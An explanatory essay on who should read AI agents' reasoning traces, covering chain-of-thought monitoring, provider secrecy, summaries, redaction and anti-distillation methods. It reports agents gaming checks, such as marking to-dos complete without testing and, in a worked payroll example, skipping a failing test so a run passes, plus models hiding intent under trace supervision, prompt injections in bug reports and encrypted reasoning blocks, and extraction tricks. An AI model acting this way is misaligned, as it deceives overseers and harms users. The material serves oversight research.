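# Who should be allowed to read an AI agent's reasoning and plans

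## What an agent's reasoning contains and who might read it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a company's email. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files, runs tests and submits a change for a person to approve. Between these steps, the model usually writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which it restates the task, tries an approach, finds a mistake and decides what to do next. The trace is often much longer than anything the person who set the task sees.

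Overseers, the people and organizations responsible for checking an agent and able to stop or correct it, want to read its reasoning traces because models sometimes write down an intention to misbehave before acting on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites traces containing phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". The same trace may also hold a customer's password, details of a company's software, and a detailed method that a rival AI developer would like to copy. Deciding who should read it therefore involves secrecy as much as safety, and AI developers, their customers and outside researchers disagree about who that should be.

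### Traces, plans, logs and answers

An agent leaves several records besides its trace. A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take. It may be part of the trace or a separate document, and many coding tools show it as a to-do list. An action log records what the agent did, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results. The final answer is what the agent hands over at the end. For a coding agent, this is typically a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes with a description. A human reviews it before the changes enter the code.

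An agent's final answer leaves out most of the process that produced it. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 coding-agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Sessions with a log averaged about 46 tool calls, such as viewing a file, editing it or running a command. A reviewer who sees only the pull request cannot tell which files the agent read, whether it ran the tests, or what it did if they failed.

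Plans have a different weakness, because an agent can tick off an item without having checked it. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions. Agents marked 322 to-dos complete after editing code, and in 186 of those cases (58%) no test or other check ran between the edit and the tick. An action log is enough to show that no check ran, but a reader has to look in the trace for the reason, which may be that the agent judged a check unnecessary or expected it to fail.

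### Why agents write so much

AI models write out their reasoning partly because they have to. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer cannot go back to an early layer for further work unless the model writes it out as a token and then processes that token as input. Korbak and colleagues explain that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

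Models also reason in writing out of habit, on tasks they could manage without it. An overseer has to care about the difference between habit and need because a habit can fade with the next round of training. The need is also shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model can complete a much larger set of tasks with no written reasoning.

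OpenAI tells customers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem, and to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when they start experimenting. Agents can produce even more because they can reason again after every tool result. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens even though they never see the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, explains that the expense is justified because a model without written reasoning has to get everything right on the first try, and in a long task the first approach is often not the best one.

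A reasoning trace may not match the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen: the model justifies an answer it had already reached, writing the trace helps the computation but the words do not describe it, or the words carry a hidden code.

### The forms in which a trace reaches a reader

The raw trace is the text exactly as the model produced it. Anyone who runs an openly downloadable model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines can read it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces do not return it to customers.

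Those customers can get a reasoning summary, a shorter account that another model usually writes. At Anthropic, the model that does the work never receives the summary. Some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching, which cover what the agent just found and what it will do next, so they are closer to a running plan than to reasoning.

Redaction means removing or masking parts of a trace before a given reader sees it. A company might mask passwords and leave the rest. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns a block with no readable text in its place.

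A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each new request needs the conversation so far, and a model that has lost its earlier reasoning performs worse. Goedecke's *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* describes two ways for a provider to preserve the reasoning trace without showing it to the customer. The provider can store the trace on its own servers and add it back to the conversation, or it can send the customer an encrypted reasoning block to return with the next request. OpenAI does the latter by default for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which an encrypted signature is always present and a readable summary is optional. A customer can therefore end up storing a large amount of text about its own business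 that it cannot read.

Finally, a reader may get no legible reasoning. Anthropic's newest models return an empty text field beside the encrypted copy unless the customer asks for a summary.

### A payroll company's agent

Suppose that a company sells payroll software. One of its engineers asks a coding agent to find out why the monthly export shows wrong totals for employees who changed jobs mid-month. The company did not build the model. It pays an AI developer for access and runs the agent itself, which makes it the deployer, and the engineer is the user. Half an hour later the agent reports that the totals are right and all tests pass. Behind that report lies a raw trace of some 20,000 tokens, with three passages that matter here:

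- While checking which programs were using the payroll database, the agent listed the running processes. One line of the listing contained the database password, and the trace repeats it.
- The trace sets out a plan: reproduce a wrong total, rewrite the function that splits a month between two jobs, run the tests, open a pull request.
- Near the end comes a remark: "The rounding test still fails. If I mark it as skipped, the run will pass."

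Secrets like the password do appear in real session logs. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes one in which a listing of running processes exposed the key to a cloud AI service, although no one had typed the key into a prompt. Of the 45 sessions that Khan and K S studied, 16 contained strings that looked like credentials.

Telling a model to leave private details out of its reasoning does not help much, at least with the open models that Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested in *Leaky Thoughts*. They gave eight models invented user profiles and told them to write placeholders instead of real values. The most compliant model, DeepSeek-R1, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value. The cause seems to be simple recollection, since a model that has to decide whether to share a user's age tends to write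 the age down first.

The remark about the test has counterparts too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists adding skip markers to tests among the ways coding agents get past their checks. In one of its cases, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser reasoned about a marker that would skip certain tests. The marker applied to versions of a software library where the feature under test does not work, which is an ordinary reason to skip a test, so such a remark is not proof of cheating. At the payroll company, an action log would show that the agent had added a skip marker, but a reader would need the surrounding trace to judge whether the agent had a good reason or just wanted the run to pass.

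### The readers and what each would gain

The first reader is usually a monitor, an automated system, typically another model, that reads an agent's actions or traces and flags suspect ones. The developer can then block the step, substitute a safer one or pass the case to its staff. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A deployer can also run monitors on whatever form of the trace it receives.

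Outside evaluators and regulators would read traces to check whether the developer's public statements about its model are accurate. A single payroll trace would be of little use to them. They would want many traces, along with the means to rerun the developer's own tests.

Other readers have no oversight role. A peer agent is another AI agent that works with, trades with or competes against the agent in question. At the payroll company, it might be a second coding agent on the same project. Competitors of the AI developer want traces for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs or traces so that it acquires the other's abilities. Traces suit this purpose because they are much more detailed than the answers users see (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). Attackers want any information that helps them break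 into a system.

| Reader | Main interest | What the payroll trace offers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's monitors and staff | Catching misbehaviour and correcting the model | The remark about the test, with the reasoning that led to it |
| Deployer (the payroll company) | Sound work, and control of its own secrets | A chance to catch a rounding error before release, and a warning to change the password |
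| User (the engineer) | Understanding and steering the agent | The plan, early enough to redirect it |
| Outside evaluators and regulators | Checking the developer's claims | One case towards an estimate of how often the model weakens tests, and how often monitors notice |
| Peer agents | Coordination, or an advantage in a negotiation | The plan, so that two agents do not rewrite the same function |
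| Competing AI developers | Material for distillation | A worked example of how a strong model diagnoses a bug |
| Attackers | A way in | The password, a description of the payroll system, and the news that one test no longer runs |

Almost no overseer needs the password, so redacting it would do little harm to oversight, provided that someone tells the company to change it. The reasoning around the skipped test is harder to redact. An overseer needs it to judge the agent, but a competitor could train on the same sentences, and masking can't stop the competitor without also hindering the overseer.

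Giving overseers access increases the risk of exposure, because someone else may obtain any copy a company makes for them. GitHub publicly shows the logs of its cloud agents on public projects, so Richards and colleagues could collect logs that included prompts and reasoning text without any developer opting in. The payroll company's private code would not have been in that collection. But private logs can also become public, and their owners do not always know what they contain. Panfilov and colleagues recovered passwords and access keys from encrypted reasoning blocks in session logs that programmers had posted online. Some of those programmers may have removed secrets from the readable text first, but they could not remove them from the encrypted blocks because they could not read those blocks.

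Sharing only summaries of the reasoning reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with passwords it was told to protect. The model almost never revealed a password in its answers to unauthorized users, but the summaries of its reasoning often included one.

People who weigh these risks differently arrive at four main views of who should have access:

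- The developer alone should read raw traces, since its monitors can act on them directly and every further reader is another possible leak.
- Users and deployers should be able to read them too, because they live with the results of the agent's work and cannot correct what they cannot see.
- Qualified outsiders, such as evaluators, government bodies and accredited researchers, should get access on agreed terms, so that the public does not have to take a developer's word about its own models.
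- Customers should keep custody of the records their agents produce, and decide for themselves when a developer, an auditor or anyone else may look.

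## The case for keeping raw traces inside the developer

A reasoning trace is most useful to an overseer if the model wrote it without regard to how it would look. A company that shows raw traces to customers has a motive to make them look good, usually by training the model. After enough of that training, a trace may look harmless only because the model has learned to write it that way. A company that keeps the traces to itself can skip that training and search them for signs of trouble.

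OpenAI made this argument in 2024. By mid-2026 Anthropic and Google had also stopped sending customers readable raw traces, although neither relied on OpenAI's argument when explaining the change.

### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw trace. The main argument has three steps:

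1. OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user.
2. Monitoring works only if the model can write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or please users.
3. A trace without that training may contain text that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want users to see it.

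OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating on either. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took competitive advantage to mean keeping other companies from training their models on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in.

OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To offset them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), companies that built products on o1 did not receive even the summary that other customers got.

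The argument depends on the trace being faithful and legible, which OpenAI assumed and did not try to show. It is also in tension with another part of the same announcement, where OpenAI said it had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and credited this with making the model more robust. On a set of harder harmful prompts, 93% of o1-preview's responses were safe, against 71% for the older GPT-4o. Teaching a model to consult rules while it reasons is different from penalizing reasoning that breaks them, but OpenAI still influenced o1's traces.

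In 2024 OpenAI said it might monitor traces in the future. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* now lists monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. The worry about training on traces has also gained support, since OpenAI reported in 2025 that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving when their traces are strongly and directly supervised.

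### How Anthropic moved from raw traces to summaries

The Chinese developer DeepSeek did the opposite with its R1 model and showed every user the full trace. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, users liked this so much that Western developers came under pressure to reveal their models' traces too.

Anthropic showed users the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for doing so. Users could check an answer more easily if they saw how Claude reached it. Anthropic's researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. People also found the reasoning interesting to watch.

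The same post gives arguments against showing users the trace. Anthropic had left the trace out of the training that gives Claude its character, so users might find the text cold, and it might contain wrong or half-finished thoughts. The trace might also misrepresent how the model decided, because Anthropic's results suggested that models very often rely on factors they never mention. Attackers could study it to design better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Much more speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might think less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. Anthropic expected the security concerns to grow as models became more capable, and called the visible trace a research preview.

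Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates the last step of OpenAI's argument, because Anthropic showed users a trace that it had not polished. In rare cases, Anthropic encrypted passages on dangerous subjects, such as weapons or cyberattacks, and displayed a notice that the rest of the trace was not available. OpenAI could in principle have done the same with o1.

Anthropic began to limit access to raw traces after three months. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it had a smaller model condense long traces. Anthropic estimated that this affected only about 5% of traces, because most were short enough to display in full. Customers who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering could ask the sales team for access to a "Developer Mode".

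Anthropic explained the change only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes a statement that the update would preserve visibility for users while "better securing our models". Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* quotes the documentation at the time, which mentioned "preventing misuse". Either phrase could refer to jailbreakers, rival developers or both.

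A later Anthropic help page, *Preserved thinking*, is much more specific. It says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop others from extracting it for distillation, which it describes as happening on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. Some of those users had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's newest models therefore reject a request if anything before a reasoning block has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the block. On several models, the rule covers only accounts created since the end of August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

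Customers saw less and less of the reasoning. Later in 2025, Goedecke still described Claude as returning its reasoning verbatim, which was true of most traces. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview omitted even the summary by default. McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, opened its session logs to inspect the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna understood from the documentation that the full text required an enterprise agreement.

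### Google's switch to summaries

Google first removed raw traces from its programming interface but left them in AI Studio, the website where software developers try out its Gemini models. In May 2025 it replaced those with summaries too. Developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, where a Google employee answered them at length. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies the employee as Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind.

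Kilpatrick gave product-design reasons, writing that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app and that a universal assistant is better without them. He did not mention safety or competitors. He agreed that developers had good uses for raw traces, and could imagine them becoming a "critical requirement" of all AI systems as models did more of their work while reasoning. Google still provided only summaries. When Panfilov and colleagues examined the three companies' interfaces in July 2026, all three had withdrawn readable raw traces.

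Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave VentureBeat a better argument for summaries than Google had. He said most users can't make sense of a raw trace, and that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on one simple planning problem. He compared summarizing a trace to a teacher solving a problem with many false starts, then presenting the solution in an order that helps students follow it. But he said a cynic might suspect that OpenAI hid its traces so that nobody would notice how incoherent they were. He also doubted whether a summary reflects what the model did internally.

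### Who can read what in late 2026

The three companies now differ mainly in their defaults and in where the encrypted copy goes. OpenAI never returns the raw text, but a customer can request a summary and choose its level of detail. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes those choices from the company's reference manual. Some of Anthropic's models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer instead. Google Cloud requires Google's encrypted signatures even at the lowest reasoning setting.

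| Provider and models | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 models | Never returned | On request | Sent to customers who do not let OpenAI store responses |
| Anthropic, current Claude models | No display setting returns it | On request; the default is an empty field | Always sent; on four of the newest models, only the account that created it, or a linked one, can use it |
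| Google, Gemini models | Not returned | Optional | Always sent |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Readable by whoever runs the model | Only if the deployer makes one | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Readable by whoever runs the model; DeepSeek also showed it to its own users | Only if the deployer makes one | None |

The last two rows cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The deployer of an open-weight model decides who else may read the trace.

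OpenAI advised these deployers to do much as it had done. Search Engine Journal quotes its statement that it had put no direct training pressure on either model's traces, so that others could study the traces and build monitors. OpenAI warned that the traces can therefore contain made-up facts and language that breaks its safety policies, and said deployers should filter, moderate or summarize them before showing them to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) adds that a trace can reveal the deployer's private instructions. If the payroll company built a help assistant for its clients on gpt-oss, its trace might repeat confidential rules about which refunds to grant.

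Ronacher, a programmer who regrets that companies hide their models' traces, came to a similar view after reading traces from open-weight models. He wrote in August 2026 that they can be so long and confusing that there is probably good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

### Which reasons concern safety and which concern commerce

In 2024, OpenAI gave in a single sentence both its safety and commercial reasons for keeping raw traces private. Both reasons lead to the same practice, so the practice does not show which mattered more. It helps to ask what each would justify on its own.

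The argument about training pressure is a safety argument, and it would hold even for a developer with no competitors. Such a developer would still dislike complaints about offensive or alarming traces and be tempted to train them away. But the argument directly supports a rule against that training, and secrecy only makes the rule easier to follow. A developer can follow the rule and still publish traces. Anthropic published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces without giving them its usual character training, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss traces without direct training pressure. It is less certain how long a developer could keep doing both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces had been fully visible for only three months when its successors came out with summaries instead, and OpenAI's reputation does not depend mainly on gpt-oss.

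The concern about harmful text is also valid apart from any commercial motive. A model may work through details of a weapon in its trace before it refuses to help, and anyone who could read the trace would get those details. Visible reasoning may help jailbreakers too. Both risks come from opening traces to the general public, which includes people who mean harm. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a government laboratory or a bank that has signed a contract. Even for ordinary users, a filter like the one Anthropic used in 2025 could remove the worst passages.

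User experience is a reason to show a summary first, perhaps with the full trace behind a button, but it justifies very little secrecy. Kilpatrick more or less accepted this when he told developers that Google could explore restoring raw traces in AI Studio.

Fear of distillation is the only reason that explains all of current practice, including the refusal to show paying business customers the reasoning behind their own work. Any customer might be a competitor or work for one, and a developer cannot easily tell from a single request. This reason is mainly commercial, but in *Preserved thinking* Anthropic also makes a safety argument, that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built to prevent cyberattacks and weapons development. A developer with no interest in profit could hold that view. The strength of the argument depends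 on how much more a competitor can learn from traces than from answers alone.

Two further reasons, privacy and integrity, do not support hiding the trace from the customer. Anthropic says it ties reasoning blocks to the account that created them partly for privacy, because a block in a shared transcript may contain private information. This protects customers from strangers, but the information is often the customer's own. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the encrypted format also keeps customers from altering a trace to feed the model false thoughts. A digital signature could let the provider detect any change while leaving the text readable.

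The exceptions companies make also suggest that they withhold raw traces out of concern about distillation. In 2025 Anthropic would give raw traces to customers who went through its sales team, and McCanna found a similar arrangement in 2026. A contract would not make the traces safe if they were too dangerous for anyone outside the company to read, but it does help against distillation, because the developer knows who the customer is and can sue. Anthropic also applied its newest restrictions to new accounts first, which fits this explanation.

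The gpt-oss release gives a rough idea of what OpenAI would do if its commercial reason for hiding reasoning traces were largely gone. OpenAI gave the models away, so it had much less to protect from competitors. It put no direct training pressure on the traces and encouraged outsiders to study them, and its remaining caution was about end users. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could not have hidden those traces, but its advice still let deployers and researchers read everything.

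Safety reasons alone would therefore support a fairly modest arrangement in which the developer doesn't train traces for appearance, gives the general public summaries, and shows raw traces to readers it has some reason to trust. Commercial reasons would be enough to support what the three companies do today, even at a company that had no plans to monitor anything.

### The objection that the developer then oversees itself

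If only the developer can read the traces, the public has to rely on the company that sells the model to report its flaws. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* objects to this on behalf of regulators, researchers and businesses that use AI for important work, and argues that competitive pressure should not override the disclosure that public trust requires.

A defender of developer-only access can reply that the objection confuses overseeing the agent with overseeing the developer. In overseeing the agent, the developer has advantages that no other reader can match. Its monitor can stop the payroll agent before it submits the code with the skipped test. The developer also sees the agent's work for many customers. One skipped test looks like a lapse to the payroll company, but if the same thing happens in thousands of sessions, the developer can recognize a habit that its training produced.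 It can then retrain the model, whereas the payroll company can only add an instruction or find another supplier.

The developer has its own reasons to look for problems in its model's traces rather than hide them. If its agents quietly spoil customers' work, it will eventually lose those customers. A model that deceives users is also a danger to the developer if it uses the same model to write its own code.

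The reply is weaker when the developer's and customer's interests differ. Suppose the developer's monitor reads the payroll agent's remark about the rounding test, and the developer only adds it to a set of cases for the next round of training. The model may improve, but the payroll company still releases software that miscalculates wages. Developer-only access would need to include a duty to tell customers about problems in their own work. The developer would also have to accept the embarrassment of reporting, perhaps often, that its product had tried to cheat.

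Summaries are not enough for outsiders to oversee the developer. The safety argument for keeping raw traces secret depends on the developer's promise not to train them to look good. An outsider who sees only summaries cannot tell whether the developer has kept that promise, because a reassuring summary could come from an accurate trace or from one that training has made look better. The developer's staff may not be sure either, if some other part of training has shaped the traces indirectly. Someone outside the company would need to examine at least a sample of raw traces and the model's training records. Giving access to a few examiners under contract would add little to the risk of distillation, so the argument for keeping traces from the public does not rule it out.

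The developer's own oversight also has a gap when a customer has zero data retention, because the developer keeps no copy of the trace. A monitor can still read the trace while the agent works. But if the monitor misses something and the payroll company discovers the wrong totals a month later, the only surviving copy is the encrypted block on the company's machines. The company cannot read it, and the developer would have to ask for it back.

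## The case for letting users and deployers read traces, and what summaries leave out

When the payroll company's clients find wrong totals, they will ask the payroll company, not the AI developer, what happened. The company chose the agent, gave it access to the database and released its code. It also paid for the 20,000 tokens of reasoning in which the agent considered skipping the rounding test. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that companies that use AI in critical applications should have access to full traces, because the risks of hiding a trace fall on the businesses and people who rely on the output.

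Instead of the raw trace, developers can give customers a summary, a redacted version, or a version altered so that competitors gain little by training on it. The customer's claim to the raw trace depends partly on how well these substitutes work.

### What a deployer would use the trace for

The most obvious use of traces is finding faults. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and checked whether the models acknowledged the influence in their reasoning, their answer or both. Someone reading only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. Models almost never mentioned a hint in the answer alone (0.5%). Traces were incomplete too. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned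 it.

At the payroll company, an engineer with the raw trace could search it for "rounding" and find the remark about the test. The company could also run its own monitor and stop such changes before release. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, rates this kind of monitoring as structurally limited for OpenAI's customers, because they receive only summaries.

A deployer also needs to know when someone else has taken control of its agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. When an injection works, the model often writes in its trace that it is following those instructions, according to Korbak and colleagues. Suppose a bug report tells the payroll agent to send a copy of the export to an outside address. The action log would show the transfer, but the trace could show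 where the agent got the idea. The company would know at once whether the address belongs to its accountant, but the developer's monitor has no way to check and might let the transfer pass.

Encrypted reasoning blocks can also carry prompt injections. Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in one, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to edit a slide. The script also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. A deployer's monitor would have found no warning sign in the readable conversation. The attack stopped working after the researchers told the providers, but deployers still have to trust that no similar attack exists.

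The people whose data the agent handled may have a claim too. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organization what personal data it holds about them. After certain fully automated decisions, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights don't entitle them to read a reasoning trace, and few employees would want to read 20,000 tokens about a payroll export. But if an employee asks why the agent opened their salary record, the company would need the trace to look for a reason, because the action log can show only that the agent opened it.

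Payment alone is a weaker argument, since buying a service doesn't usually entitle customers to the supplier's working papers. But paying does give them a reasonable claim to check how much they bought.

### How providers make summaries and what gets lost

The model that writes the summary is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the work. The provider can also filter out dangerous or private details at this stage. Customers see only the summary, so they can't tell whether the summarizing model left something out by mistake or because it was repetitive or sensitive.

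On a set of programming problems, Panfilov and colleagues found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was roughly five times as long as the summary. At that ratio, the payroll trace would shrink to about 4,000 tokens. Much of the missing text would be false starts and repetition. Most readers would not miss it, but an overseer may need the false starts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did not test this, but they warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

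Panfilov and colleagues did compare some summaries with the reasoning behind them. They reconstructed the hidden traces of 18 answers by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6 Sol to problems from a mathematics competition. They kept only reconstructions whose length was within 5% of the provider's own token count, then read every pair. Most of the losses they describe are small, but some would matter to an overseer:

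- Opus recalled a possible value for an area, put a question mark after it, and went on to calculate a different value. The summary gave the discarded value as a fact, and two sentences later gave the correct one.
- In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Eight of the summaries made this clear. In the ninth, "Let me verify by computing" became "Let me set up coordinates", so a reader could think that the answer came from the calculation.
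- One summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its reply. It contained no mathematics, although the trace was full of it.

A similar change could hide the problem in the payroll trace. "The rounding test still fails. If I mark it as skipped, the run will pass" might become "I'm resolving the last test issue so the run can complete." The second version fairly describes what the agent was doing, but it would give an engineer or a monitor little reason to investigate.

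These 33 comparisons show that summaries can lose important details, but not how often this happens in agents' everyday work. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Algaba and colleagues tested how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. Deployers most need to know how many hijacked agents or weakened tests a monitor would miss if it read a provider's summaries instead of raw traces, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this. Only the providers can easily make one, because only they have both the summaries and the raw traces.

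Reasoning summaries are sometimes empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, even though the models used between 1,700 and 3,500 hidden tokens on average.

Summaries may not protect a model from copying well enough to justify withholding full traces from customers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a weak model expand summaries into full-length traces and trained a small model on the result. They then gave the small model reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from its correct answers. The small model ended up about as good at mathematics as one that had started from the original traces. If this holds for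 larger models and other tasks, summaries deprive customers of evidence, while a determined competitor needs little more than some extra processing to get around them.

### What redaction removes and misses

Redaction should suit deployers better than summaries because it leaves the rest of the wording intact. How well it works depends on how the provider finds the text to remove.

The simplest method is pattern matching, in which a program searches for strings with a known form, such as an email address, a card number or whatever follows "password=". It is fast and predictable, and would catch the payroll database's password if the password appeared in one of those forms. It would probably miss a password that looks like an ordinary word in the middle of a command, or a sentence in which the agent describes the password as the company's name followed by the year.

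A classifier is a model that reads the text and judges which parts are sensitive. It can catch a password in an unusual place, but tends to flag far too much. Panfilov and colleagues used two classifiers to look for private information in reconstructed traces. The first flagged 27,165 of 315,320 reasoning blocks. The second checked 6,950 of those and found a real privacy problem in only 1,028, or about 15%. Many of the false hits were placeholders, names of settings or invented benchmark data. The researchers meant the first pass to catch as much as possible, so its false hits are unsurprising, but the figures do not measure how many secrets it missed.

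Over-flagging can make a trace less useful for debugging. File and repository paths were the largest category in the first pass, with 31,380 hits, but only 373 remained after the second. If a provider masked every path in the payroll trace, the engineer might learn that the agent had skipped a test but not which one.

The provider can also withhold a whole block, as Anthropic did with some dangerous passages in 2025. This avoids leaving a half-masked passage that still gives away a dangerous method. But it would not hide an ordinary password, and a false alarm would hide the entire block. An agent doing a legitimate check of the payroll database for security holes could set off a false alarm.

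| Method | The password | The remark about the test | Other effects on the payroll trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Removed if it has a familiar form or label | Kept | Leaves the description of the payroll system readable |
| Classifier | Probably removed, even from an ordinary sentence | Kept, though the test's name may go | May mask harmless file names and settings |
| Whole-block withholding | Kept unless something dangerous triggers the filter | Lost if it is in the same block | May remove the plan as well |

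Redacting the readable text of a session leaves the original in the encrypted blocks. Asking the agent to clean up the session can make matters worse. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model given this task often rereads the whole conversation and lists in its hidden reasoning the secrets it is supposed to remove.

### Traces altered to resist copying

Researchers have also tried to give customers a full-length trace that is useless for distillation. In their experiments, the teacher is the model the provider wants to protect, and the student is the model a competitor trains on the teacher's traces.

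Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the trace while the teacher is writing it. A language model normally assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling adjusts them in favour of tokens that would harm a student. The provider does not know which student a competitor will use, so it uses a model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method has three steps:

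1. Before any sampling, the provider calculates which small change to the proxy's internal settings would make it worse at a task such as mathematics. It keeps both the original proxy and a slightly worsened copy.
2. For each possible next token, it compares the probability q that the original proxy gives the token with the probability q′ that the worsened copy gives it. The difference is Δ = (log q′ − log q) / ε, where ε is the size of the change. If Δ is positive, training on this token would push the proxy towards its worsened version.
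3. It gives each token the score log p / τ + λΔ, where p is the teacher's own probability and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. It then converts the scores back into probabilities and picks a token.

λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%, with τ equal to 1. If λΔ is 0.7 for the second token and zero for the first, the second token's weight roughly doubles, which makes the two about equally likely. The sentence may still make sense, but the provider has chosen its wording partly for the effect on a student.

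Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. Distillation left the student less accurate than before, while the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly. Making the teacher's choices random enough to have the same effect on the student cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

The traces themselves are less reassuring. Savani and colleagues print one from a setting where the teacher scored 82%. Its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is easy to follow, apart from a misplaced "1000" and a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". In a trace from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, it starts with "XML-Rpc", "fiber" and a refusal to help, then correctly solves a problem about a painter's sales. At 28%, most of the trace is gibberish in two languages. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*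 (2026) therefore argues that a defence should be judged on how fluent and usable its traces are, as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

The protection may not last either. Javaheri and colleagues applied the method at three strengths, which cut their teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three harmed the student at first. After further reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. The strongest version did lasting harm, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

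In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) left the teacher model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its finished traces. To find an effective instruction for the rewriter, they had one model propose candidates and measured how much each harmed a set of proxy student models. The most effective instruction was to use dense technical vocabulary that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

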